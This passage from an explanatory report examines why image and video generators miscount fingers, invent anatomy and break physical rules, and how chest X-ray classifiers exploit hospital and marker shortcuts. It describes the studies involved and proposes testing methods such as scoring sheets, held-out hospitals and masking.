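On faces, a different version of the theory fitted one of the two architectures better. In this version, each patch can only come from the same position in a training image. That network had apparently learned where eyes and mouths go.

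Attention is a bigger limitation. Most modern generators use attention layers, which break the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of an image influence each other directly. For a network with attention, trained on small photographs of objects, the median *r*² fell to 0.77. The ideal denoiser, which only reproduces training images, scored 0.48 on the same pictures, so the local theory still explained some of the network's output. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have turned the patchwork that the equations predicted into a coherent object.

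Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* reported the match as an "average accuracy of 90%". That wording could mislead readers, because the figure is an *r*² value, not the share of pictures that the theory got right. In the same article, the physicist Giulio Biroli called the work an important part of the story but not the whole of it. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026), which builds on the theory, describes it as a potential mechanism. That level of confidence seems right for current image generators.

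### How often the hands are wrong

Messy training pictures can't fully explain extra fingers in generated images. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took a diffusion model pretrained on faces and trained it further on 5,050 clear photographs of hands, each with exactly five fingers. Between 11% and 16% of the hands it then generated had the wrong number of fingers, depending on the sampling method. A second program counted the fingertips and was over 99% accurate when checked against human counts.

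Fu and colleagues report that using more denoising steps often increased counting errors. With one sampling method, going from 25 steps to 100 raised the share of all pictures with counting errors from 12.95% to 14.55%. Most of that increase came from having more countable pictures, as the share too deformed or blurred to count fell from 18.06% to 10.63%. Among countable pictures, the error rate rose from 15.8% to 16.3%.

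They also trained a version that generated an outline mask of the hand along with the picture. In one setting, this cut counting errors from 15.99% to 9.66%. The result fits the idea that a model does better with a simple description of the whole shape, though it isn't a direct test of locality. The Fréchet inception distance, the usual measure of image quality, worsened from 23.42 to 32.07 (lower is better), so a tester who relied on it would have preferred the model that made more mistakes with fingers.

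The most useful measurement for complete pictures of people comes from Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*. They wrote 500 prompts, split equally among basic anatomy, gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and whole-body poses. Gemini-3-Pro judged whether each picture contained a severe and obvious error, such as a sixth finger, fused fingers or a joint bent in an impossible direction. They told it to ignore fingers hidden for a good reason and to pass the picture if unsure. Eleven people also judged pictures from all 500 prompts.

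| Pictures with an anatomical error | Gemini-3-Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 41.7% | 45.2% |
| FLUX.1-dev, after extra training | 28.9% | 26.8% |
| SDXL | 87.3% | 97.5% |
| SDXL, after extra training | 76.4% | 85.7% |

The automatic judge agreed with people in 82% of cases, including comparisons between pairs of pictures. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that marked every picture from the original SDXL as a failure would have agreed with people 97.5% of the time.

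SDXL dates from 2023 and FLUX.1-dev from 2024, so these rates don't describe the newest commercial generators. The rates also depend on the prompts. FLUX.1-dev had an error rate of only 22.3% on 1,250 descriptions from a separate collection of scenes such as dance and acrobatics.

The extra training used 10,652 pairs of nearly identical pictures, one with plausible anatomy and the other with a local error, such as a malformed hand. The improvement therefore came from examples of how correct and incorrect anatomy looks. The models may have learned something about joints, or they may have learned only which shapes to avoid.

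Other sources give examples of errors but no usable rate. In *IMAGINE-E* (2025), five of six generators, all except DALL-E 3, produced extra fingers on one prompt. *HandEval* (2025) describes a fake photograph of a child earthquake survivor, which a six-fingered hand helped expose. *ArtifactLens* (2026) compared five collections, and hand defects were the most common label in each. These labels indicate which defects people notice, but not how often a generator makes them.

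A tester could ask for the same hand open, half closed and in a fist, which checks the skeleton more directly than counting fingers does. The fingers should fold at the same joints each time, and the lengths between the joints should stay consistent after allowing for perspective. The tester could also ask for a hand partly hidden behind an opaque mug, then have the generator make the mug transparent. The fingers that appear should connect to the parts that were already visible.

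### Medical illustrations

Illustrations of surgery are a harder test because they show structures that ordinary photographs of hands never do. In *Limitations of Artificial Intelligence Generated Images for Hand Surgery Patient Education*, Duggan, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) asked image generators for labelled pictures of the surgical approach to five conditions: carpal tunnel syndrome (a compressed nerve at the wrist), Dupuytren contracture (thickened tissue that pulls the fingers towards the palm), trigger finger (a tendon that catches), arthritis at the base of the thumb, and de Quervain tenosynovitis (irritated tendons on the thumb side of the wrist).

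The abstract says there were five generators but lists six. Six is correct, since 5 conditions × 6 generators × 50 pictures gives the reported total of 1,500. Three reviewers with surgical or medical training gave each picture up to 2 points on each of five criteria: legible labels, detail and clarity, accurate anatomy, the right surgical site, and absence of invented anatomy. The average totals out of 10 were:

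| Generator | Carpal tunnel | Dupuytren | Trigger finger | Thumb arthritis | De Quervain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E | 4.99 | 6.87 | 5.38 | 6.01 | 5.47 |
| Gemini | 4.07 | 3.36 | 3.69 | 5.81 | 4.53 |
| DeepSeek | 3.80 | 3.68 | 4.03 | 5.15 | 4.05 |
| Midjourney | 2.93 | 2.57 | 2.51 | 4.15 | 3.86 |
| Stable Diffusion | 2.76 | 2.88 | 2.62 | 5.00 | 2.63 |
| Craiyon | 1.48 | 1.75 | 1.72 | 2.01 | 1.41 |

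The scores behind these totals were uneven, because a picture can look finished even when almost everything in it is wrong. DALL-E scored a perfect 2.00 for detail and clarity but only 0.80 for accurate anatomy. Midjourney scored 1.99 for detail, which accounts for most of its total on trigger finger.

The reviewers found some invented anatomy in 1,497 of the 1,500 pictures, or 99.8%. These errors ranged from one spurious blood vessel to a picture that no longer resembled a hand. DALL-E averaged 0.96 on this criterion, where 1 means that the inventions didn't distract from the picture, so most of its errors were probably mild.

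Duggan and colleagues compared the generators with an assumed control that scored a perfect 10 every time. They found no significant difference for DALL-E's pictures of Dupuytren contracture (*p* = 0.10), even though those pictures averaged only 6.87. With 50 pictures and a standard deviation of 1.35, that average is about 16 standard errors below 10, so the result probably reflects the rank-based test they used. Real illustrations mixed in with the generated ones would have been a better control, because nobody checked whether the reviewers would have given a textbook picture full marks.

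A smaller comparison, *Dall-E in hand surgery*, shows that a model can draw the visible anatomy of a hand correctly while making errors in the anatomy beneath the skin. GPT-4o's drawing of hand muscles had the right number of digits and some identifiable muscles, but also misplaced tendons, mislabelled structures and misspelled names. DALL-E 2 drew the wrong number of digits. The newer model did better on the part that ordinary photographs show, but one drawing from each model can't establish a trend.

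The same problem appears in pictures of hearts. The review *Artificial intelligence in biomedical visualization and education* describes a study by Temsah and colleagues of 110 DALL-E 3 pictures of normal and malformed hearts. The graders judged 80.8% of them anatomically incorrect or fabricated, and 85.2% had incorrect text. In another study covered by the review, ChatGPT-4o rated AI-generated pictures of eye surgery more favourably than people did. Testers should therefore check a model's scores against an anatomist's before using it as the judge.

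*Beyond Pattern Recognition* concludes from such errors that current generators have no knowledge of functional anatomy. The errors alone don't prove this, because a model might represent a structure and still draw it badly. They do show that the pictures aren't safe to use without expert review.

### A scoring sheet

*A Validity Analysis of Text-to-Image Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, which covers drawings of the face and skull, calls for better evaluation scales. A single accuracy score can't show whether a model left out a tendon or added one that doesn't exist. The sheet below separates four kinds of error. Its examples come from the carpal tunnel, where the median nerve and nine tendons pass under a ligament at the wrist.

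| Error | What to count | Divide by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented structure | Drawn structures that match nothing in the body | All structures drawn | A second large nerve beside the median nerve |
| Missing structure | Required structures that are absent without a good reason | All required structures | No ligament over the tunnel |
| Wrong connection | Real structures that attach, cross or continue in the wrong way | All connections that can be checked | A tendon that stops in the middle of the palm |
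| Wrong label | Labels that are illegible, misspelled or attached to the wrong thing | All labels drawn | "Median nerve" pointing at a tendon |

Before generating any pictures, the tester should list the required structures and connections and decide how much detail the intended audience needs. An illustration for patients may reasonably show fewer than nine tendons. Each mistake should count only once. If a tendon is missing, its connections should be marked as impossible to check rather than wrong, and a correctly drawn nerve with the wrong name should count only as a labelling error.

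Suppose the list has 8 structures and 10 connections. A picture contains 6 of the required structures and 3 invented ones, so the invention rate is 3/9 (33%) and the missing rate is 2/8 (25%). Only 7 connections can be checked because the others involve missing structures, and 2 of those 7 are wrong (29%). If 3 of the 6 labels are wrong, the labelling error rate is 50%.

The connection score is the most relevant to hidden structure. A model can imitate the look of a tendon without attaching it in the right place, and where it attaches determines which joint it moves. Generating each picture with and without labels helps, since a bad label may reflect trouble writing text rather than a mistake about anatomy. At least two people should score the pictures independently, with some textbook pictures mixed in and without knowing which pictures came from the model.

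### When the X-ray identifies the hospital

Diagnostic classifiers, by contrast, receive a real image of the anatomy but may give the right answer without using the part relevant to the diagnosis. The pneumonia detector mentioned at the start of this report comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

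They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Chance is 0.5. The models were trained on one hospital system or on two, and the results were:

| Training data | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both together | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

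Zech and colleagues found that the model trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each source separately. The combined score was higher because it included comparisons between X-rays from different hospitals. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

The figures for the full dataset show why. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A random pair therefore has a 73% chance of containing a Mount Sinai case and a healthier NIH image, which the hospital rule ranks correctly. In about 25% of pairs, both images come from the same source and the rule can only guess:

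AUC ≈ 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.86

A separate network identified the source of over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, so the cue was easy to use. To test whether the cue affected the model's performance, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each source. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the two training sources. When it was about ten times as common at one source, the model did better on new images from the training sources but not on images from Indiana. This controlled comparison is the study's best evidence that the model learned the shortcut.

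The combined model had the highest score of the three in Indiana, so its fall from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show that combining the data harmed it. The 0.931 was misleading. The Indiana scores are also uncertain, because that dataset contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% interval for the combined model ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

### COVID-19 and the letters on the film

Early COVID-19 detectors had an even worse version of this problem. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced a common design in which all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative images from another, so a model could separate the diagnoses using any difference between the collections. In their first dataset, the 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came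 from the NIH.

The models did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on a second dataset from a region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset, although the Spanish images came from more similar sources. The problem persisted with simpler networks, and when DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them.

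Attribution maps often highlighted the small letters that mark the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues tested this cue by swapping the markers between COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative images. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the editing itself is unlikely to have caused the change. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, probably because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

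DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease, but the evidence for this is less direct. They showed that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, so these cues might have helped the models even on the external images. However, this doesn't establish how much of the remaining performance depended on them.

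Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found high accuracy on data from the training sources and poor accuracy on data from new ones. They suggest that differences in X-ray machines and patient positioning were partly responsible.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes a knee X-ray study by Hill and colleagues in which a network predicted with moderate accuracy which patients avoided refried beans. The article calls this task impossible for a model with real understanding, but an X-ray may contain clues to age, sex or where the patient lives, any of which could be related to diet. Similar experiments can be used to check a dataset. If a network can predict something that the anatomy shouldn't reveal, the images contain cues that a diagnostic model could also exploit.

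### What newer audits look for

Some audits test the dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks designed to detect a particular cue and checked whether that cue alone could separate COVID-19 images from the rest. Differences in sharpness and contrast were enough to separate them in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as side markers or positioning.

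*SHORTKIT-ML* lists further examples from earlier research. In one, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fracture labels perfectly. Another involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A model can learn to find the drain, in which case it would do best on patients who already have a diagnosis and could miss those who still need one.

### Testing at an unseen hospital

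An external test uses images from a hospital that contributed nothing to training. The following procedure avoids the main problems in the studies above:

1. Keep all the data from at least one hospital out of training and out of any choice between models.
2. Score each hospital separately, since a pooled score can reward the model for recognising the source.
3. Report the number of positive cases and a confidence interval. With 39 cases, even a large drop may be hard to detect.
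4. Check that the hospitals define the disease in the same way.
5. Compare scores within groups that might provide a shortcut, such as men and women, or images from portable and fixed machines.

The choice of healthy controls also matters. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes models trained on one British dataset and tested at two independent hospitals, one in Leeds and one in Spain. The researchers also redefined the groups for some of the Leeds patients, for example by counting other kinds of pneumonia as positive. If a supposed COVID-19 detector does just as well after that change, it may be detecting pneumonia in general.

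A lower score at the new hospital suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it, and the drop could instead come from different equipment that makes the images harder to read. A stable score is also inconclusive, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals. The marker swap was useful because it changed one suspected cue without changing the signs of disease.

### Masking the organ

Masking needs no second hospital. The tester hides the organ that should determine the diagnosis and measures how much performance remains. It is a more precise version of removing the whole image, which many medical question sets fail to penalise. These are invented results for a lung disease:

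| Constructed example | AUC | Above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Lungs hidden | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Everything except the lungs hidden | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Equal area outside the lungs hidden | 0.88 | 0.38 |

The model keeps 80% of its performance above chance when the lungs are hidden, so most of the useful information is available outside the lungs. The scores for the two regions add up to more than the score for the whole X-ray because the regions contain overlapping information. The last row controls for the damage that any mask might do.

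A mask that follows the edge of the lungs still reveals their size and outline, so a plain rectangle is safer. Masked images also look unlike the training images, which can lower the model's score for reasons unrelated to anatomy. Training a new model on masked images avoids this problem but, like removing the whole image, tests the dataset more than the original model.

*Mask of Truth* applied several kinds of masks to medical images. On chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence that networks could use irrelevant regions. On eye photographs used to detect glaucoma, the scores showed no sign of a shortcut, but the researchers warn that one could still be present. A network may use the wrong feature within the right part of the eye, and a mask wouldn't necessarily reveal that.

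A tester has to edit the contents of the organ to find a shortcut that relies on them. *RoentMod* adds one synthetic abnormality to a normal chest X-ray and measures how a classifier's predictions for all other abnormalities change. The added abnormality tended to raise the predicted probability of others. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since lung and heart diseases often occur together and the editing model might add signs of both. A radiologist should check that the edited image contains only the intended change.

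Masking is a poor way to test whether a model relies on a chest drain to detect a collapsed lung, because the drain lies over the lung and a mask would hide both the drain and the disease. A better test includes collapsed and expanded lungs, each with and without a drain, just as Waterbirds pairs each type of bird with each type of background. A model that detects the disease should tell collapsed from expanded lungs both in patients with drains and in those without.

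## Training models on data whose hidden rule is known

When a commercial image generator draws a bad shadow, a tester can't tell whether the model failed to learn how shadows work or the training pictures were full of bad shadows. To rule out bad training data, the tester can write a program that draws images that always follow a chosen rule, train a model from scratch on them, and measure how well the new images it generates follow the rule.

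The measuring program can also make mistakes, such as misplacing an edge or missing a pale object. The tester should run it first on the training images, which all obey the rule, so any violation it reports is a measuring error. If its length measurements are off by 3% on those images, a 3% error in the generated images is not evidence against the model.

### Suns, poles and shadows

Han and colleagues used this method to find out whether diffusion models learn exact relations between visible features. They had seen Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1 Dev draw shadows in the wrong direction and sunflowers that didn't face the sun. In their wider comparison of generators, however, they picked out the unreasonable pictures by hand, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. They then designed four artificial tasks, each with a coarse rule and an exact one:

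| Task | Coarse rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow are on opposite sides of the pole | Sun, top of the pole and tip of the shadow lie on one straight line |
| B: two rectangles in perspective | The nearer one is longer | Their distances from the viewer fix the ratio of their lengths |
| C: two touching circles | The radii differ | One radius is √2 times the other |
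| D: one square above another | The upper one is smaller | The lower one's sides are 1.5 times as long |

The exact rule for the shadow follows from similar triangles. Let *l*₁ be the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, *h*₁ the height of the sun above the top of the pole, *h*₂ the height of the pole and *l*₂ the length of the shadow. The ray that just touches the top of the pole drops by *h*₁ over the distance *l*₁, then by *h*₂ over the distance *l*₂ before it reaches the ground at the tip of the shadow. A straight ray has the same slope throughout, so:

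*h*₁ / *l*₁ = *h*₂ / *l*₂, which gives *l*₁*h*₂ = *l*₂*h*₁

(The drawn sun acts like a nearby lamp. Rays from the real sun are practically parallel.)

Suppose that *l*₁ = 0.3, *h*₁ = 0.2 and *h*₂ = 0.3, all as fractions of the image's width. The shadow should then be 0.3 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 0.45 long. If a model draws a shadow 0.30 long on the correct side of the pole, the picture follows the coarse rule but not the exact one, and most people would probably not notice the error.

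Han and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 32-by-32-pixel images, using 4,000 for the shadow task and 2,000 for each of the others. For each task, they checked 2,000 generated images with a program that found the objects by colour, marked an image as invalid if an object was missing, and otherwise measured the objects. To score how closely the images followed the exact rule, they plotted one side of the equation against the other and computed *R*², which is 1 when all the points lie on a straight line. It was close to 1 for the training images, so the program could recover the rule from images that followed it.

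| Task | Invalid images | Images breaking the coarse rule | *R*² for the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shadow | 30.15% | 1 | 0.85 |
| B: rectangles | 40.45% | 0 | 0.83 |
| C: circles | 41.75% | 0 | 0.57 |
| D: squares | 24.90% | 0 | 0.79 |

Only one of about 5,255 valid images broke a coarse rule, but the images did not reliably follow the exact relations in any task. The *R*² values exclude the most extreme 5% of measurements, so the results with all measurements included were probably somewhat worse.

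The success on coarse rules is limited evidence that the model connected the shadow to the light. Every training image had the sun and the shadow on opposite sides of the pole. As Han and colleagues point out, a model could break this rule only by producing an arrangement it had never seen. It could therefore follow the rule just by learning which arrangements occur.

According to the description of the shadow data, the sun was always twice as high as the pole, so *h*₁ equals *h*₂ in every training image and *l*₁ must equal *l*₂. The constructed example above, with its unequal heights, could not have occurred in this training set. A model could have satisfied the exact rule by making two lengths equal, without using the triangle's geometry. The models didn't reliably manage even this easier version, which makes their failure more striking. But a perfect score would not have shown that a model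 had learned the geometry. To test for that, the data would need suns at many heights above poles of the same height, with some combinations held out for testing.

### How much of the error is pixels?

In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the four lengths in the constructed example are 9.6, 6.4, 9.6 and 14.4 pixels. If a program draws them correctly but rounds each to a whole number, they become 10, 6, 10 and 14. The ratio *l*₂*h*₁ / (*l*₁*h*₂), which should be 1, is then 0.84. In an image twice as wide, the same rounding gives 1.04. A tester who measured small pictures without checking the program first would find violations of the rule in correct drawings.

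Han and colleagues enlarged the images to 128 by 128 pixels before measuring them, and report that the training images then followed the rules precisely. Enlarging an image adds no information, but the blended colours at an edge can help a program place the edge between two pixels. The shadow task may also have been easy to check this way because equal lengths tend to round to the same number.

Pixel size matters more when the tester counts the images that are exactly right. Han and colleagues found only 10 shadow images whose ratio was within 1% of the correct value, and these weren't copies of training images. A 1% band is very narrow for lengths of around ten pixels, so the count would be easier to interpret alongside the share of training images within the same band.

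Low resolution could also help explain why the circles had the lowest score. Han and colleagues suggest that rules about size are harder to learn than rules about position because the cues are less explicit. But some of the circles were only about three pixels across, so an error of half a pixel would change the ratio a great deal. They repeated only the shadow task at 64 by 64 pixels, and the results hardly improved. The shadow results also didn't improve much with 20,000 or 40,000 images, larger transformer models, or ten times as many training epochs (passes through the data). Low resolution is therefore unlikely to explain the shadow errors, but it could still explain the circles' low score.

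In a plain-language summary for the ICML machine learning conference, Han and colleagues report the same division between coarse and exact rules on real-world datasets.

### A theorem with a strong assumption

Han and colleagues also prove that a certain simple diffusion model can't learn an exact rule, however long it trains. In their setting, an image consists of separate patches. The first contains a fixed pattern at strength *ζ*, and the second contains another pattern at strength 1 − *ζ*, so the two strengths always add up to 1. A perfect denoiser would use both patches to estimate *ζ*, and its two estimates would add up to 1 too. Leaving out a factor for the noise level, the model's error is:

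error = average of (sum of the two estimated strengths − 1)²

The theorem gives a lower limit for this error that stays above zero. It applies to a two-layer network with polynomial units, where each neuron receives input from only one patch and each patch contains many more numbers than it has neurons.

The result depends mostly on this last assumption. Suppose the true strengths are 0.3 and 0.7, but noise makes them look like 0.35 and 0.75. A perfect denoiser would correct both estimates because their sum is too high. The network in the theorem can't compare the patches, so it can't make this correction.

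The theorem doesn't explain the errors in the main experiments, because those models had attention layers, which can make such comparisons. The limit in the theorem comes from the restricted network. Han and colleagues conclude that the usual training objective for diffusion models is incompatible with exact rules, but their own analysis suggests otherwise, because the perfect denoiser minimises this objective and obeys the rule.

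They then tried to correct the models by adding a classifier trained to distinguish images that obeyed the exact rule from images that obeyed only the coarse one. They used it to steer either the last part of the denoising or all of it. *R*² rose from 0.57 to 0.67 for the circles, from 0.85 to 0.90 for the shadows, from 0.79 to 0.84 for the squares and from 0.83 to 0.85 for the rectangles. Discarding finished images that a classifier rejected worked about equally well. Even on clean images, however, the classifiers chose the right one of three classes only 60–80% of the time, compared with a third for guessing. The method also requires the tester to know the exact rule in advance, which is rarely possible for photographs.

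### Some rules are easier than others

Two other experiments show how much the result depends on the rule. In *When rule learning breaks*, Wang, Finn and Liu trained diffusion transformers on 6-by-6 grids of black or white pixels. The pixels were divided into groups, and each group had to have an even number switched on. Deeper models learned the rule for larger groups, but only up to a limit. This rule is unusually hard because a model can't learn a rough version of it first. If all valid patterns are equally common, any part of a group looks completely random, and the rule can be detected only from the whole group.

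In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on data from a simple artificial grammar, which builds large pieces out of smaller ones. Given enough examples, the models learned how the pieces combine. With this grammar, a model can make progress by grouping small features before it has learned the larger structure. The failure on exact lengths therefore doesn't show that diffusion models can't learn hidden rules in general.

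### An alphabet with fixed letter counts

An image generator can also draw every part of an image correctly and still get the whole image wrong. Deshpande, Anastasio and Brooks tested this with two GANs, ProGAN and StyleGAN2, in *A Method for Evaluating Deep Generative Models of Images* (2021). One of their training sets had 131,072 images, each an 8-by-8 grid of letters. Every image contained exactly 24 Hs, 16 Ls, 8 Xs, 8 Ys, 4 Zs, 2 Ks, 1 V and 1 W. The positions varied, but certain letters were always paired, such as X with Y.

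Most of the generated letters were well formed. The measuring program failed to recognise about 1 letter in 6,250 from ProGAN and 1 in 73 from StyleGAN2. For each GAN, Deshpande and colleagues then examined 10,000 images in which it recognised every letter. Only 18 images from ProGAN and 6 from StyleGAN2 had the right number of every letter. (They say that 59% of 10,240 StyleGAN2 images had all their letters recognisable, which would leave about 6,000, so it is unclear how they obtained 10,000.)

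They describe the correct images as the result of rare chance, but a simple calculation suggests that the GANs had learned something about the counts. Suppose a model filled each of the 64 squares independently, choosing letters in the right overall proportions. The probability of getting all the counts right would be:

*p* = 64! / (24! × 16! × 8! × 8! × 4! × 2!) × (24/64)²⁴ × (16/64)¹⁶ × (8/64)¹⁶ × (4/64)⁴ × (2/64)² × (1/64)² ≈ 0.00002

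That is about 0.2 images in 10,000. ProGAN produced about 80 times as many and StyleGAN2 nearly 30 times as many. The GANs apparently kept the counts closer to the target than independent choices would, but the counts were almost never exactly right.

Averaging over many images hid errors in individual images. A statistical test of whether the letters could have come from the right proportions rejected only 119 of the ProGAN images and 72 of the StyleGAN2 ones. A similar mistake in anatomy would be a set of chest images with the right average number of ribs but the wrong number in almost every chest. About 37% of the Ys from ProGAN also appeared without their paired X, which never happened in the training data.

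The same GANs did much better on a rule about fixed positions. In another training set, bright squares formed one of eight patterns and never appeared in 24 of the 256 places on the grid. About 98% of the generated images matched one of the patterns exactly, and none had a bright square in a forbidden place. A model can learn that a place is always dark from that place alone, but to get a count right, as with fingers, it has to coordinate the whole image.

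### Balls that change speed

Video makes it possible to test rules about how things move. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models on simulated videos of simple shapes. In the basic experiments, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided without losing energy, or a ball fell in a curve under gravity. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest. Kang and colleagues then compared the speed of each ball in every frame with the correct one:

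error = average of |generated velocity − correct velocity|

For a ball moving at constant speed, the best model had an error of 0.012 on new videos in which the ball's size and speed were within the training range. Measuring the simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010, so most of the model's error came from the measurement. For balls outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large.

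More data didn't reliably help outside the range covered in training. One model's error there was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. Making the models larger didn't solve the problem either. Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone is not enough for a video model to discover physical laws. Their experiments support this for models of up to a few hundred million parameters trained only on these videos, but don't directly test much larger models trained on more varied data.

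Nothing in the training videos establishes what happens at higher speeds. "Balls keep their speed" fits them all, but so does "balls keep their speed within this range". The failure shows which way these models generalise when the data fit both rules. (The experiments with orbits and street maps, described under "Seeing which rule a model carries into a new task", address a similar question.)

The models' mistakes suggest that they were copying similar training videos. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When they tested it on speeds in between, it often made the balls speed up or slow down towards the training speeds. A model trained with a smaller gap between the two ranges handled most of the missing speeds correctly. For collisions, a model also did well on missing combinations of speeds if the training data surrounded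 them, but badly on combinations outside the range of that data.

Another model trained on videos of balls moving left or right at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0. Given the first frames of a slower ball, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction, which a model trained on movement in one direction never did. Kang and colleagues suggest that the closest matches in its training data were videos of balls moving the other way. But a ball moving right at 1.0 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. So if the model was matching training videos, it must have used something besides velocity.

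### Which features win

Kang and colleagues crossed pairs of features, much as Waterbirds crosses birds with backgrounds, to find out which similarities mattered most. In one experiment, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a video of a blue ball. In the model's continuation, the ball turned into a blue square. The model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 tests of colour against shape.

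From all such pairs they ranked the features from most to least persistent: colour, size, velocity, shape. Some steps in this ranking are less certain than others. Their project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes the preference for size over velocity as slight and visible mainly at extreme values. They also found that the model could combine colour and size most of the time. The evidence is much clearer that shape gives way to the other three features and that velocity gives way to colour.

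The order may reflect how much of the picture each feature affects. Changing a ball's colour alters every pixel in it, while replacing it with a square of the same width adds only the corners, about 21% of the square's area. This would fit the earlier evidence that networks rely on prominent features. A tester could check by using large objects with small coloured marks, so that shape affected more pixels than colour.

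### New combinations

The most encouraging results come from scenes with several objects. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes in which objects fell and collided. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, including balls, bars and jars, which allows 70 combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 of these combinations and tested them on 10 others. People judged whether each generated video looked physically wrong.

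| Model | Combinations in training | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| Larger | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| Larger | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| Smaller | 60 | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations included every possible pair of object types, but the model still failed on two-thirds of the new scenes. With 60 combinations it did much better. Kang and colleagues take this as a reason to collect more varied data instead of just more data. But they used 100,000 videos per combination, so variety and quantity increased together. Training on 60 combinations with only 10,000 videos each would separate the two effects, because the total would stay at 600,000 videos.

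These results also use a more lenient measure than the earlier ones. A person can see a ball pass through a wall but might not notice one moving 10% too fast. A low share of abnormal videos is therefore similar to passing Han and colleagues' coarse rules.

In smaller experiments, the models combined events across space and time. After training on videos that showed either a moving square or a ball bouncing off a wall, one model correctly generated both events at once. It therefore did more than replay whole training videos, though it could have reused pieces of them.

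Some errors occurred because the frames lacked detail. A one-pixel difference can determine whether a ball fits through a gap, and the first frame may not show it clearly. Kang and colleagues also gave a model the initial positions and speeds as numbers or text, along with the frames. Neither format improved predictions within the training range, and text made predictions outside it considerably worse. So missing information in the frames was probably not the main problem for simple collisions.

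### Testing newer video models against physics

A tester who didn't train a video model can still use a law of physics as the known rule, but it is harder to measure whether the model's videos follow it. A generated video has no reliable scale or frame rate, so a ball that appears to fall too slowly might be a large ball seen from far away. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by comparing two objects in the same video. Two blocks of different mass should take the same time to slide down identical slopes with the same friction, whatever the scale. A ball dropped from twice the height of another should take √2 (about 1.41) times as long to fall.

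The benchmark has 529 scenes based on real recordings and covers eight kinds of motion, including falling, rolling, collisions and pendulums. For most of them, the law makes two quantities, *F*₁ and *F*₂, equal, and the score measures how close they are:

score = 1 − |*F*₁ − *F*₂| / (|*F*₁| + |*F*₂|)

For the falling balls, *F*₁ is the ratio of the heights and *F*₂ is the square of the ratio of the times. A correct video has *F*₁ = *F*₂ = 2 and scores 1. For projectiles and momentum, the score is only the share of scenes in which the right object travels farther.

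Thozhiyoor and colleagues tested six generators, including Veo 3.1 and two sizes each of Wan2.2 and Cosmos 2.5. None scored above 0.42 overall, although all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common benchmark of visual quality. The larger versions weren't more physically consistent than the smaller ones. The researchers removed videos that got the basic motion wrong before scoring, such as those where a dropped object didn't move down, so those failures can't account for the low scores.

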